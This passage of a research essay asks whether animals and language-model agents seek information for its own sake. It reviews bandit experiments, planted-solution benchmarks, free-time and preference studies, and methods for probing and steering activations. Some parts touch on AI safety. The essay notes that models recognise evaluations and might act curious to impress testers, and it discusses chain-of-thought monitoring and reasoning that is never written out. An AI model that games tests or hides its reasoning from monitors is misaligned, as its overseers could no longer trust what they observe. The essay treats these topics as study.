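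### Animals that choose early news

Animals can't explain their choices, but researchers can let them practise until they have had every chance to learn that information is useless. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two options, waits perhaps ten seconds, and then gets food or nothing. One option immediately gives a signal that shows whether food is coming, while the other leaves the animal to find out at the end of the wait. Nothing the animal does during the wait changes what it gets.

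Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the informative option. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka showed this in macaques in 2009. In 2011 they reported that the preference was stronger when the outcome was more uncertain, and that the monkeys valued news more when it came sooner. Monkeys also gave up some of their reward to get the news early (Blanchard and colleagues, 2015). Pigeons and starlings show the strongest preference, choosing the informative option even when it gives them only a fifth as much food. Rats stop choosing it when they have to give up too much reward for it. Goldfish show no preference for it, even though they learn how the options work.

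These results are hard to explain as a routine for a particular action, because the animal has to learn an arbitrary response, such as pecking a panel, that never brings it more food than the alternative in the experiment. In this respect the informative option is like the new button in the room with the doors.

Recordings from the monkeys' brains also fit a terminal motive. Dopamine neurons that represent the value of food and water also represent the value of information, according to Ajuwon and colleagues. In the earlier example of the sign, an agent that wanted only prizes also had a positive learning signal when it saw the arrow, because the arrow raised the reward it expected. That explanation doesn't work for a monkey choosing between two options that give the same amount of water on average, because choosing the informative one doesn't raise the amount it should expect. On Schroeder's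 theory of desire, the recordings are therefore some evidence that the monkey wants the news as an end. But the neurons could respond the same way if monkeys like good news more than they dislike bad news.

### Pleasant waiting and misplaced habits

The main alternative to curiosity as an explanation is that good news outweighs bad. Suppose each second of expecting food is worth 1 to an animal, and each second of knowing that none is coming is worth −1. At even odds over a ten-second wait, early news is worth 5 − 5 = 0 on average. If the animal mostly ignores bad news, and each second of it is worth only −0.2, early news is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The animal then has a reason to choose the informative option, but it values looking forward to food rather than the information itself. In a simpler version that doesn't require pleasure, the good signal becomes attractive because it has often come before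 food.

Both versions predict that animals will lose interest in a signal that can bring only bad news. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons do, which weakens the evidence that pigeons give up food out of curiosity. Rats preferred the informative option even when no noticeable signal announced that food was coming, which suggests that an attractive signal doesn't fully explain their preference. The two motives can also work together, and results from rats and monkeys are consistent with this.

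A different explanation is that the preference comes from habits that are useful outside the laboratory. Suppose the informative option gives food 10 per cent of the time and the other gives it 50 per cent of the time, and any food arrives after ten seconds. In the wild, an animal that saw the bad signal could leave at once. It would wait only when food was coming, so it would get one item for every ten seconds of waiting. At the uninformative option it would wait twenty seconds for each item on average. If finding the next chance to feed takes little time, the informative option is better. In the laboratory, leaving early doesn't bring the next chance any sooner, so an animal with the same preference gets four-fifths less food than it would from the other option.

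Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2015 after studying starlings. They argue that the birds stop attending to the task when they see the bad signal, so the rest of the wait doesn't count against the informative option. This is similar to cached seeking, with natural selection in place of training. It explains well why the birds give up so much food, but in its original form it couldn't explain why rats stop choosing the informative option when it would lose them a lot of food. It also leaves open how selection produced the preference. If selection made early news rewarding in itself, the animal would now value the news as an end, even though the preference evolved because it helped animals find food.

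Early news might also be useful in ways the experimenters didn't intend. An animal that knows food is coming can salivate or move closer to the feeder, and one that knows no food is coming can save its energy. These small benefits could explain a preference when both options give the same amount of food, but they are unlikely to make up for losing four-fifths of it. Misunderstanding is also a weaker explanation here than in the school-choice experiment, because the animals repeatedly experience the loss. But a bird may learn what each signal means and still be unable to override a way of choosing that works in the wild.

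Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity in animals comes from rhesus macaques. Macaques also choose to see what they would have got from an option they didn't take. This is harder to explain as looking forward to food or preparing for it, because they will never receive the outcome they learn about. The information could still help them choose better next time, so this is a good test of terminal seeking only when the next choice is unrelated to the last. Most other experiments have offered animals only information about their next meal, and we might expect an animal that valued information for its own sake to want other kinds too.

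## What experiments on language-model agents have found

A language model can read the instructions for a psychology experiment and respond in text, so researchers can give it the same tasks they give people. They started with bandit tasks. In 2023 Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on one called the Horizon Task. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 did little directed exploration. CogBench followed in 2024 with tasks from several areas of psychology. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports that its results varied widely between models and tasks. Later experiments give models more freedom and more tools. Stronger models than any in these experiments are now in use, so the numbers below describe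 only the models tested.

### Bandits, with and without reasoning

Zhang and colleagues compared six models with people on two bandit tasks. The stationary bandit has two arms with fixed average payouts, and each game lasts ten rounds. The changing bandit has four arms whose average payouts drift from round to round, and each game lasts 300 rounds. The human data came from earlier experiments, with 45 people on the stationary bandit and 31 on the changing one. Both the models and the people had instructions to earn as much as they could.

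To separate directed exploration from randomness, the researchers fitted each player's choices with the formula

P(arm k) ∝ exp{β[Q_k + φS_k + ρI_k]}

Here Q_k is the player's estimate of arm k's reward, S_k is the uncertainty in that estimate, and I_k is 1 if the player chose arm k in the last round and 0 otherwise. A higher β means choices are less random, and a higher ρ means the player repeats the previous choice more often. The weight φ measures directed exploration, much as the information bonus does in the Horizon Task.

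For people on the changing bandit, φ is about 0.9. Suppose a familiar arm has an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 2, while a neglected arm has an estimate of 47 and an uncertainty of 6. Leaving repetition aside, the arms score 51.8 and 52.4, so a typical person leans slightly towards the neglected one. If φ were −0.5, the scores would be 49 and 44, and the player would avoid the neglected arm because of both its lower estimate and its greater uncertainty.

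Zhang and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned by asking them to think out loud before choosing or by changing the setting that controls their built-in reasoning. On the stationary bandit, the basic models chose more randomly than people when they answered immediately, and did less directed exploration. Reasoning increased directed exploration (φ). Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the human level, and DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini passed it, but GPT-4o-mini stayed below. On the changing bandit, reasoning usually raised φ, but the models remained well short of people, and φ was still negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

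The effect of reasoning suggests that these models explore at least partly because they work out that exploring is useful. A model that valued information for its own sake shouldn't need to reason before choosing the unfamiliar arm. But reasoning could also help a model recall the standard textbook rule for bandits, which is to add a bonus for uncertainty, and the model could then follow that rule without considering what the information is for. The formula can't separate these possibilities because it fits one φ to a whole game, and so can't show whether exploring stopped by the last round.

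The bandit task with changing payouts is a better test of whether a model values information for its own sake. The payout of an ignored arm keeps drifting, so the player becomes less certain about it and has more reason to check it. A model with a negative φ avoids the arms it knows least about. This is hard to reconcile with a strong general desire for information, unless an even stronger dislike of uncertainty hides that desire. Such a model also explores too little for the goal in its instructions.

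### Choosing what to learn

Molinaro and colleagues used a game in which players choose their own goals, whereas in a bandit task the instructions set the goal. The game has six potions, each with a fixed recipe that the player discovers by putting two or four ingredients in the right order. On every trial, the player picks a potion to attempt, picks the ingredients, and then sees either the potion or an empty flask. After a short practice, players complete 144 free-choice trials and then take a surprise test on every recipe. The 175 people who played got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so the researchers attribute their efforts mostly to intrinsic motivation. Five language models each played a text version 50 times.

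People succeeded on 40 per cent of their free trials and 64 per cent of the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free trials and worse on the test, because they mostly found a potion they could make and kept making it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly at both stages, and so did Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human choices.

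GPT-5's repetition counts against it having an interest in discovering recipes, because it could easily have experimented more. No recipe had more than 24 possible orders, so a player could find all six within 144 trials by trying every order, and a failed trial only left an empty flask. Lack of interest may not be the whole explanation, though. The researchers ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and when they asked GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reason step by step, the drop between the free trials and the test became somewhat smaller. Part of the problem may therefore be that the models didn't stop to consider the other potions.

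Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better candidate for a terminal motive, since it learned recipes that nobody had asked it to learn. But it may have expected a test or aimed to be able to make every potion, in which case the recipes were a means. Its behaviour with step-by-step reasoning fits these explanations slightly better. When reasoning this way, it cycled through the six potions more often than people did. Repeating a known potion taught it nothing, because the recipes never changed and its prompt still contained its earlier attempts. The game forced it to choose something on every trial, but regular cycling looks more like practice than a search for facts.

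The story around the game also affected performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when acrobatic moves replaced the potions and actions such as "arch" and "tuck" replaced the ingredients. With invented words instead, its success during the free trials did not rise. The underlying puzzle was the same each time, so a general desire to solve it should have been about equally strong. The difference seems to come more from skills or habits tied to particular subjects.

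### Answers in plain sight

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use an answer when they come across one. For each task in three benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, the researchers planted the complete solution where the agent was likely to see it. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which consists of everyday errands in simulated apps, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

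The table gives the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared on the agent's screen, followed by the percentage in which the agent did anything with it.

| | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81, 37 | 79, 50 | 80, 50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98, 17 | 53, 6 | 94, 15 |
| AppWorld | 98, 0.5 | 100, 0.3 | 91, 6 |

These agents had an instrumental reason to look at the planted file. gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks without the file and 81.7 per cent when the prompt told it to find the file and run it. That is a gain of about 37 percentage points, and reading the file took one command. When the file was there but the prompt didn't mention it, the agent completed 55.9 per cent, so it got less than a third of that gain. An agent trying only to finish the task should have opened the file nearly every time.

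The convergence argument assumes that an agent can tell when information is worth having, and this is the premise that failed. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify the written reasoning from runs in which an agent saw the solution and left it alone. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. On every benchmark, the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5 per cent of these runs. On SWE-Bench, more than 96 per cent of them contained no mention of the solution. Renaming the file didn't help. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 7 per cent of runs when the file was called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md, compared with 8 per cent when it was called SOLUTION.sh. It seems more likely that the agent never registered what the file was than that it was showing restraint.

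Cached information-seeking explains this pattern well. The agents listed the files in a folder, as they had probably done at the start of many training tasks, but didn't check whether anything in the list should change their plan. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training encourages this because the output of a command in training examples nearly always fits what the agent was already doing. Adding a file-editing tool lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate of using the solution on SWE-Bench from 17 to 11 per cent. The researchers conjecture that agents with an editor start editing instead of looking around first. They also tried three kinds of extra training meant to make agents take notice of what they found, and none worked.

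More reasoning did help on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11 to 37 per cent. The 37 per cent also depended on a prompt that told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. With a plainer prompt, the figure was 23 per cent. A message asking the agent to reflect, sent when the file appeared, raised the figure to 53 per cent. Newer models that reason more may therefore do better, but on AppWorld gpt-oss-120b almost never used the solution at any reasoning setting.

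The experiment provides less evidence about terminal motives. An agent with a general taste for information might be expected to open a file with such an odd name, but only if it had registered the file. The same inattention that leaves a useful answer unused could therefore just as easily hide a taste for information.

### Free time

Agents that are busy with a task may have little opportunity to show curiosity. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models no task. The prompt told each model that it had some free time and could do whatever it liked, on any topic. The model could use a command line, search the web, fetch web pages and end the session early. Each model had 20 sessions of up to ten turns.

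Across the 20 models, those with higher scores on an index of general capability tended to use their tools more often (correlation 0.65) and cover more distinct topics in a session (0.56). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as images of the Mandelbrot set, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early.

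That last detail suggests a mundane explanation for the trend. A model that can't use a search tool will cover few topics even if it is strongly disposed to seek information, and a model that completes more turns has more chances to change the subject. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.56 means that capability accounts for only about a third of the variation between models in the number of topics covered.

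Obedience could explain much of the activity too. Developers train these models to respond to prompts with something substantial, and a prompt that lists a terminal and the web may work as a request to use them. Wang and colleagues let the model stop at any time, but they used only one wording of the prompt. If telling the model that doing nothing was equally welcome made sessions much shorter, obedience would look like the better explanation.

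Imitation is also hard to rule out. A programmer with free time might draw fractals or read about space, and a model that learned from human writing could reproduce the pattern. When Wang and colleagues asked the same models to write about anything they wanted, another model labelled 84 per cent of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. Twenty models from ten companies would be unlikely to agree so closely if each had developed its own interests. The researchers argue that many of the preferences they found are not easily explained by what developers trained for. But they had no access to base models, which have learned only to predict text, so they couldn't test how much of the pattern came from human writing.

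Not all of this activity was information-seeking. A model that draws the Mandelbrot set probably learns little, because its training data already contain long descriptions of the set. GPT 5.4's reading of the news is a better example, since the news could contain information that was new to it and that it had no evident use for. But the model had no other task, so it gave up nothing by reading. A terminal seeker would behave this way, but so would an obedient or imitative model, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer one explanation.

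Wang and colleagues also had models choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose. Models strongly preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. They also preferred abstract questions, of the kind their own free writing would answer, to almost all others. These preferences don't establish intellectual curiosity, because a model that explains a concept is using knowledge it already has and may have no interest in finding anything out.

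### Letters and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to charging for content. They built a virtual building with four rooms and put 20 letters to the model in each. One room had letters on subjects the model had earlier said it would like to discuss, such as consciousness. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model first toured the building and saw the opening words of each letter. It then had 10 or 20 minutes to move around and read, and it replied automatically to whatever it read.

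In some sessions, once the model had read four letters, it had to pay to enter a room. It received 200 coins, and entry cost 20 coins for its favourite subjects and 2 for criticism. In other sessions, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering a room with its favourite subjects and 20 for one with criticism. The table shows the average number of letters that each of two models read per session, with favourite subjects first and criticism second. Each average covers ten sessions.

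| | No coins | Favourite subjects cost most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |

A third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had no clear favourite when there were no coins, and read mostly criticism when criticism paid.

Opus 4 kept choosing its favourite subjects at ten times the price. This is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because one payment of 20 coins gave access to all 20 letters in a room, and the model had 200 coins with no stated use. Opus 4 also sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. The model read its first four letters before it learned about the coins. The averages appear to include them, so those letters could account for Opus 4's narrow lead of 3.6 to 3.3 when criticism paid more.

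It is also doubtful that the model was paying for information. Each letter started an exchange in which the model wrote a reply, so a liking for conversations about consciousness would explain its choices even if it had no wish to learn. Opus 4 spent a large share of its time pausing to reflect, and at times refused to read on until it had reflected. An agent that mainly wanted information would have had reason to read more letters instead. Whether the model wanted to talk or to learn is less important for Tagliabue and Dung's purpose, which was to measure preferences that might matter for a model's welfare.

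When the criticism room paid the most coins, Sonnet 3.7 kept walking in and out of it after it had stopped reading, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Nobody had told it that coins were useful. The simulated mouse similarly kept collecting keys after it had run out of chests. A routine learned from games and puzzles, where coins are usually worth having, would explain Sonnet 3.7's behavior. A model might gather useless facts for the same reason.

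### Counting questions

Other researchers measure curiosity by the questions a model produces. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) told models to assume they came from a particular country and write questions on a given topic. They compared these with questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models' questions were more open-ended than people's and differed less from country to country. But the models wrote questions because the prompt told them to, and they got no answers, so the comparison shows how well a model can imitate a curious person's style but not whether it would seek information itself.

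In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) looked instead at questions from four collections of conversations between people and assistants, excluding any that users had asked the model to write. In one collection, people had written the assistant's side. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to sort the questions, and human annotators agreed with it 92 per cent of the time on whether a question was curious. Curious questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?", made up 17 to 28 per cent of the total. Many of the others asked for task details or kept the conversation going.

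Borah and colleagues say they use "curiosity" for observable behaviour and attribute no inner state to the models. That caution is needed because their categories don't correspond to motives. They count "What topic should this be about?" as not curious, but it is a clear case of instrumental information-seeking, since a model can't write the essay without an answer. They count "What assumptions are you making?" as curious, but a tutor may already know the answer and ask for the student's benefit. A model that asks this question could be trying to help, following a pattern from its training, or trying to find something out.

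Asking a question therefore doesn't show why the model asked it. The model's next action is more informative. If the model asks to get the answer, it should tend to ask again when the user ignores the question, and it should have no reason to ask when the answer is already in the conversation. Counting questions doesn't measure either tendency.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, measured which information models judge worth pursuing. They paired each of 142 short arguments with 71 possible objectives, asked 11 models whether the argument was worth pursuing for each objective, and recorded the probability of a "Yes" answer. The models often disagreed, with most pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. One argument was that a multi-party system could make majorities rarer. Every model judged it worth pursuing when the objective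 concerned multi-party systems, but when the objective was about opposing collectivism, Llama 3.3 70B gave "Yes" a probability of 1.00 and three Qwen models gave it 0.00.

Because the prompt states an objective, these are judgements about usefulness and don't reveal a motive. They do make other experiments harder to interpret. Two agents with the same goal may open different files because they disagree about which ones will help, and an agent that reads something an observer considers irrelevant may have expected it to be useful.

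### A test that seems to be missing

A brief search found no experiment in which a language model gives something up to get information it knows is useless. The study with the letters comes closest.

One difficulty in designing such a test is finding something that a model would rather avoid. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that tedious work might serve. They offered models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. With lengths matched across jobs, models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. An experimenter could therefore let a model choose between sorting 40 words and sorting 80 and then learning the age of a building. The session would end immediately afterwards so that the model could not use the answer. In control sessions, the extra sorting would instead bring a passage of the same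 length containing nothing new to the model. If a model accepted the extra work for the building's age but not for the uninformative passage, obedience or a fondness for reading text would not easily explain its choice.

The experimenter would also have to check that the model knew the information was useless, since De Lima and Yang found so much disagreement about what is worth pursuing. Asking the model beforehand what it could do with the answer would help. Varying the amount of extra work would also help, because a model that has only learned to act curious should stop accepting the offer once the work becomes substantial. Expense is not much of an obstacle, as Wang and colleagues paid about 800 dollars to run all 20 of their models.

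A harder problem is that recent models often recognise when someone is evaluating them. A model that suspected a test of curiosity might do the extra sorting to seem curious, and the information would then be a means to making a good impression. Placing the offer inside an ordinary job, such as repairing a company's billing software, would make the model less likely to suspect a test.

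## What can be read from inside an agent

A model that suspects a test of curiosity can change what it does, but it probably has less control over the computation behind its choice. Investigators with access to a network can record and alter that computation, which can settle questions that observing behaviour cannot. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two small networks. In one, four noisy units feed back into one another, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain. At a certain delay, both networks have the same output probabilities for every input, so investigators who only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

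Ordinary training can produce such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 networks on one task, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Two agents that both read every sign could therefore differ internally, even if developers trained them the same way.

### What each explanation predicts

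In an instrumental seeker, an estimate of the sign's usefulness should control whether the agent walks to it. In a terminal seeker, an estimate of uncertainty or novelty should directly raise the value of the walk, regardless of what the information is for. In a cached seeker, a sign detector should trigger the walk, and neither estimate should affect whether the agent walks.

An experimenter can arrange situations in which these quantities differ. Suppose the sign gives both the prize's location and the building's age, and two ages are equally likely, so reading it removes 2 bits of uncertainty.

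| | Both doors unbolted | Left door bolted | Both doors unbolted, same facts posted at the entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the sign | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty it would remove | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Sign in view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A mistaken seeker that believes the bolt has a 60 per cent chance of coming off should have a usefulness estimate of 3 in the middle column, where the correct value is 0. An investigator who could read that estimate would see the mistake directly.

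Finding uncertainty or usefulness represented inside an agent doesn't identify its motive. An instrumental seeker must track its uncertainty to estimate how useful the sign is, and a terminal seeker that also wants the prize must estimate usefulness too. The two explanations differ in which quantity the agent's choice depends on.

### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network's activations are the numbers its layers compute while turning an input into an output. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from those activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, while it navigated small mazes written as text. One probe identified the contents of each square with roughly 70 per cent accuracy. On average, 58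 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct in the maze as the probe decoded it. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than from indifference to the goal. The same method could help to distinguish an agent that seeks information because it mistakenly expects it to be useful from one that seeks information for its own sake.

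A probe can find information that the network never uses. It can also calculate something that the network doesn't. For example, a probe that receives an arm's wins and losses could learn to calculate the uncertainty about that arm. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by comparing probes of different sizes, and found that larger ones were not consistently better at predicting the agent's next moves. They also found that replacing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change the agent's actions. Replacing them had an effect only when it was done in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

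Researchers can intervene causally on an activation by setting it to zero, adding something to it, or replacing it with one from another run, and then watch how the behaviour changes. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in a coding model that had a list of steps to program. They studied attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current position, and found 122 whose combined output identified the next step. They could turn this output into a correct description of the step about 90 per cent of the time, about three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When they transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96 per cent of cases.

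This is good evidence that the model uses what the researchers found. But the evidence concerns steps listed in the prompt, and an agent could represent "read the sign" this way whether reading was a means, an end or a routine.

### Suppressing the reward to come

A more decisive experiment would suppress the agent's representation of the prize and check whether it still seeks information. Suppose both doors are unbolted and an investigator makes the agent represent the prize as worth 0. The instrumental seeker now loses 1 by reading the sign and gains nothing, so it should stop. The terminal seeker, which values knowing the building's age at 3, still gains 3 − 1 = 2 and should continue. To distinguish the terminal seeker from a cached seeker, the investigator can also make the agent represent the age as already known. To test for a mistaken seeker, the investigator would bolt the left door.

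| | Prize represented as worthless | Age also represented as known |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Stops | Stops |
| Terminal | Continues | Stops |
| Cached | Continues | Continues |
| Mistaken | Stops | Stops |

Many trained agents store an estimate of the return from each action, and a cached seeker may walk to the sign because past prizes left that action with a high estimate. Suppressing the estimate would stop the cached seeker too, so the investigator has to suppress the representation of the prize itself, which an instrumental seeker uses to work out what the walk is worth. Some agents may not have such a representation. Rentschler and Roberts's agents that learned only from the current attempt's reward are a rough counterpart in training, and they kept exploring in the bandit.

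An agent may also stop because the intervention has damaged it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a language model would solve a problem, and found that under 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. They then set the most important 1 per cent to zero in one early layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Recall of facts also changed little. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these neurons may matter for other reasons, such as having unusually large activations. If suppressing expected reward destroys an agent's ability to reason, we can't infer its motive from the fact that it then ignores the sign. The investigator could check for such damage by instructing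 the agent to walk to the sign and report what is on it.

Investigators can also make the opposite error, because networks often carry the same information by more than one route. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off their 122 heads from the task description, the model still carried out the next step about as well as before. Its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250. So if an agent keeps seeking information after a narrow intervention, it may still be using its estimate of the prize, by a route the investigator missed.

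Xu and colleagues also found neurons that track prediction errors. Their activity peaks at unexpected progress and dips at mistakes. On Schroeder's theory of desire as reward, one might look for a similar peak when an agent learns a useless fact. These neurons aren't suited to that test as they are, because the researchers selected them for predicting changes in the chance of a correct answer. A fact that was rewarding for its own sake might register elsewhere in the agent.

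### Agents that match the ideal

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) took the earliest close look inside agents that had learned to explore, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used meta-reinforcement learning to train networks with memory on four kinds of two-armed bandit, and trained others on ten prediction tasks. For each task they could calculate the Bayes-optimal agent, which updates its beliefs perfectly and does as well as possible on average. The trained networks behaved almost identically to this agent.

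Mikulik and colleagues then compared the agents' internal states. They treated each agent as a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive and produces an output at each step. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates every state of N into a state of M so that

- when both machines receive the same input, the translated states still correspond, and
- the outputs from corresponding states are the same.

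Neural networks satisfy this only approximately, so the researchers trained another network to act as φ and measured the remaining differences. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained ones well, but the reverse did not always hold, probably because the trained agents remembered more than they needed. For example, the ideal predictor of a coin is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, since only the counts matter, but a trained network may distinguish the two histories.

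The Bayes-optimal agent explores only because information improves its later choices. If a trained agent performs the same computation, we don't need a terminal preference for information to explain its exploration. This is the best evidence so far that training on task reward alone can produce purely instrumental information-seeking, but it has several gaps.

The states in the comparison record evidence, such as each arm's wins and losses, and a terminal seeker would need the same records. In the bandits, even untrained networks had states that translated well, because a large random network tends to give every history its own state. A terminal preference for information would have to show in the outputs. For bandits, the researchers compared outputs by the total reward they earned. Trying the unfamiliar option on the last choice loses only 0.1 on average in the earlier example, so this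 comparison could easily miss a weak preference.

The match also doesn't rule out a cached seeker. Mikulik and colleagues computed the ideal bandit policy from Gittins indices, which are calculated in advance and combine an arm's expected reward with the benefit of learning more about it. A network could learn the equivalent of a table of these indices in training and then just look up the answer. It would behave perfectly in familiar bandits, but might keep exploring in a new one where the information had no use.

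### Novelty and usefulness in language models

Language models are too complicated to compare with an ideal agent in this way, but researchers can look for the relevant quantities. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, LLaMA 3.1 70B discovered 25, and o1, a reasoning model, discovered 177.

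Pan and colleagues measured how uncertainty and empowerment influenced each choice. They defined an element's uncertainty as √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of trials and t is the number of times the player has used the element. At trial 100, an unused element scores about 2.1, and one used nine times scores about 0.7. An element's empowerment is how many further discoveries it is likely to lead to, so "human" scores far above "alien". Most models' choices depended on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment, while o1's depended on both.

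To see why, Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. In LLaMA 3.1 70B, features correlated most strongly with uncertainty at layer 2 (0.73) and with empowerment at layer 72 of 80 (0.55). The features that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. They conclude that the model makes its choice before it has computed which elements are promising.

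This ordering does not establish that the model is a terminal seeker, choosing by novelty before it computes usefulness. Zeroing the empowerment feature at layer 72 reduced the model's already slight use of empowerment, so the choice can't have been final at layer 1. Zeroing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so uncertainty may have been driving its exploration, or the model may have needed that feature to follow the game at all. The "uncertainty" is also little more than a count of past uses, which a simple habit of picking neglected elements would track equally well. And because the instructions were to discover new elements, trying neglected ones served the assigned goal.

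In an earlier experiment, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, increased a model's exploration by altering its activations. Without this intervention, the model soon settled on one arm of a two-armed bandit, even when both arms had the same average reward. They averaged its activations from just before each choice, giving more weight to choices that were harder to predict. Adding the resulting vector back during play made the model switch arms more and express more doubt in its written thoughts. But the vector tracks how undecided the model is about what to do. Adding it could make the model hesitate and gain information only as a by-product, so the experiment doesn't show that the model valued learning.

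### Preferences that depend on the persona

A terminal motive requires an internal representation of how good an option is, to which uncertainty could contribute. Language models seem to have such representations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered two models thousands of choices between tasks, used the choices to estimate how much each model favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict this from activations. They counted a representation as evaluative only if it predicted the model's preferences, changed when those preferences changed, and altered the model's choices when researchers altered it.

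The probe's direction in Gemma 3 27B passed all three tests. Its predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the model's actual preferences. Telling the model in a prompt that it adored cheese raised the scores of tasks about cheese. Adding the direction to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other could move the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99. In 2026, Anthropic found that representations of emotions in Claude predicted the model's preferences among 64 activities, and that steering with them shifted those preferences.

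Gilg and colleagues also had the models adopt different personas, such as the default helpful assistant or an evil character. When Gemma played the assistant, its harmless responses scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones on the same topics. Under the evil persona, the harmful responses scored 1.2 points higher. A probe trained only on the assistant's choices could still predict and steer the other personas' choices, so the personas share part of the mechanism behind their choices even though they favour different things.

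Such a probe could test whether a model values information for its own sake. If the option of learning a building's age scored higher than the option of reading an equally long passage with nothing new in it, even when the model knew the age was useless, that would suggest it does. A high score alone wouldn't be enough, because useful means presumably score highly too. The result would also hold only for the persona tested. A model might value useless facts when playing an inquisitive scholar but be indifferent to them as a billing assistant. If so, there is no single answer to whether the model values information.

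### What a model writes before it acts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and anyone with access to the text can read it without a probe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, suggest that the reasoning may help reveal a model's goals, values and reasons for acting. For example, an agent that writes "the error may mention an employee's address" before opening the folder of staff emails has at least offered an instrumental reason for opening it.

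*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives some reason to trust a model's written reasoning. Information in a standard language model passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to go through the written text at some point. But this applies only to long chains. Deciding whether a sign is worth a short walk requires comparing 9 with 5, which a model can easily do without writing anything.

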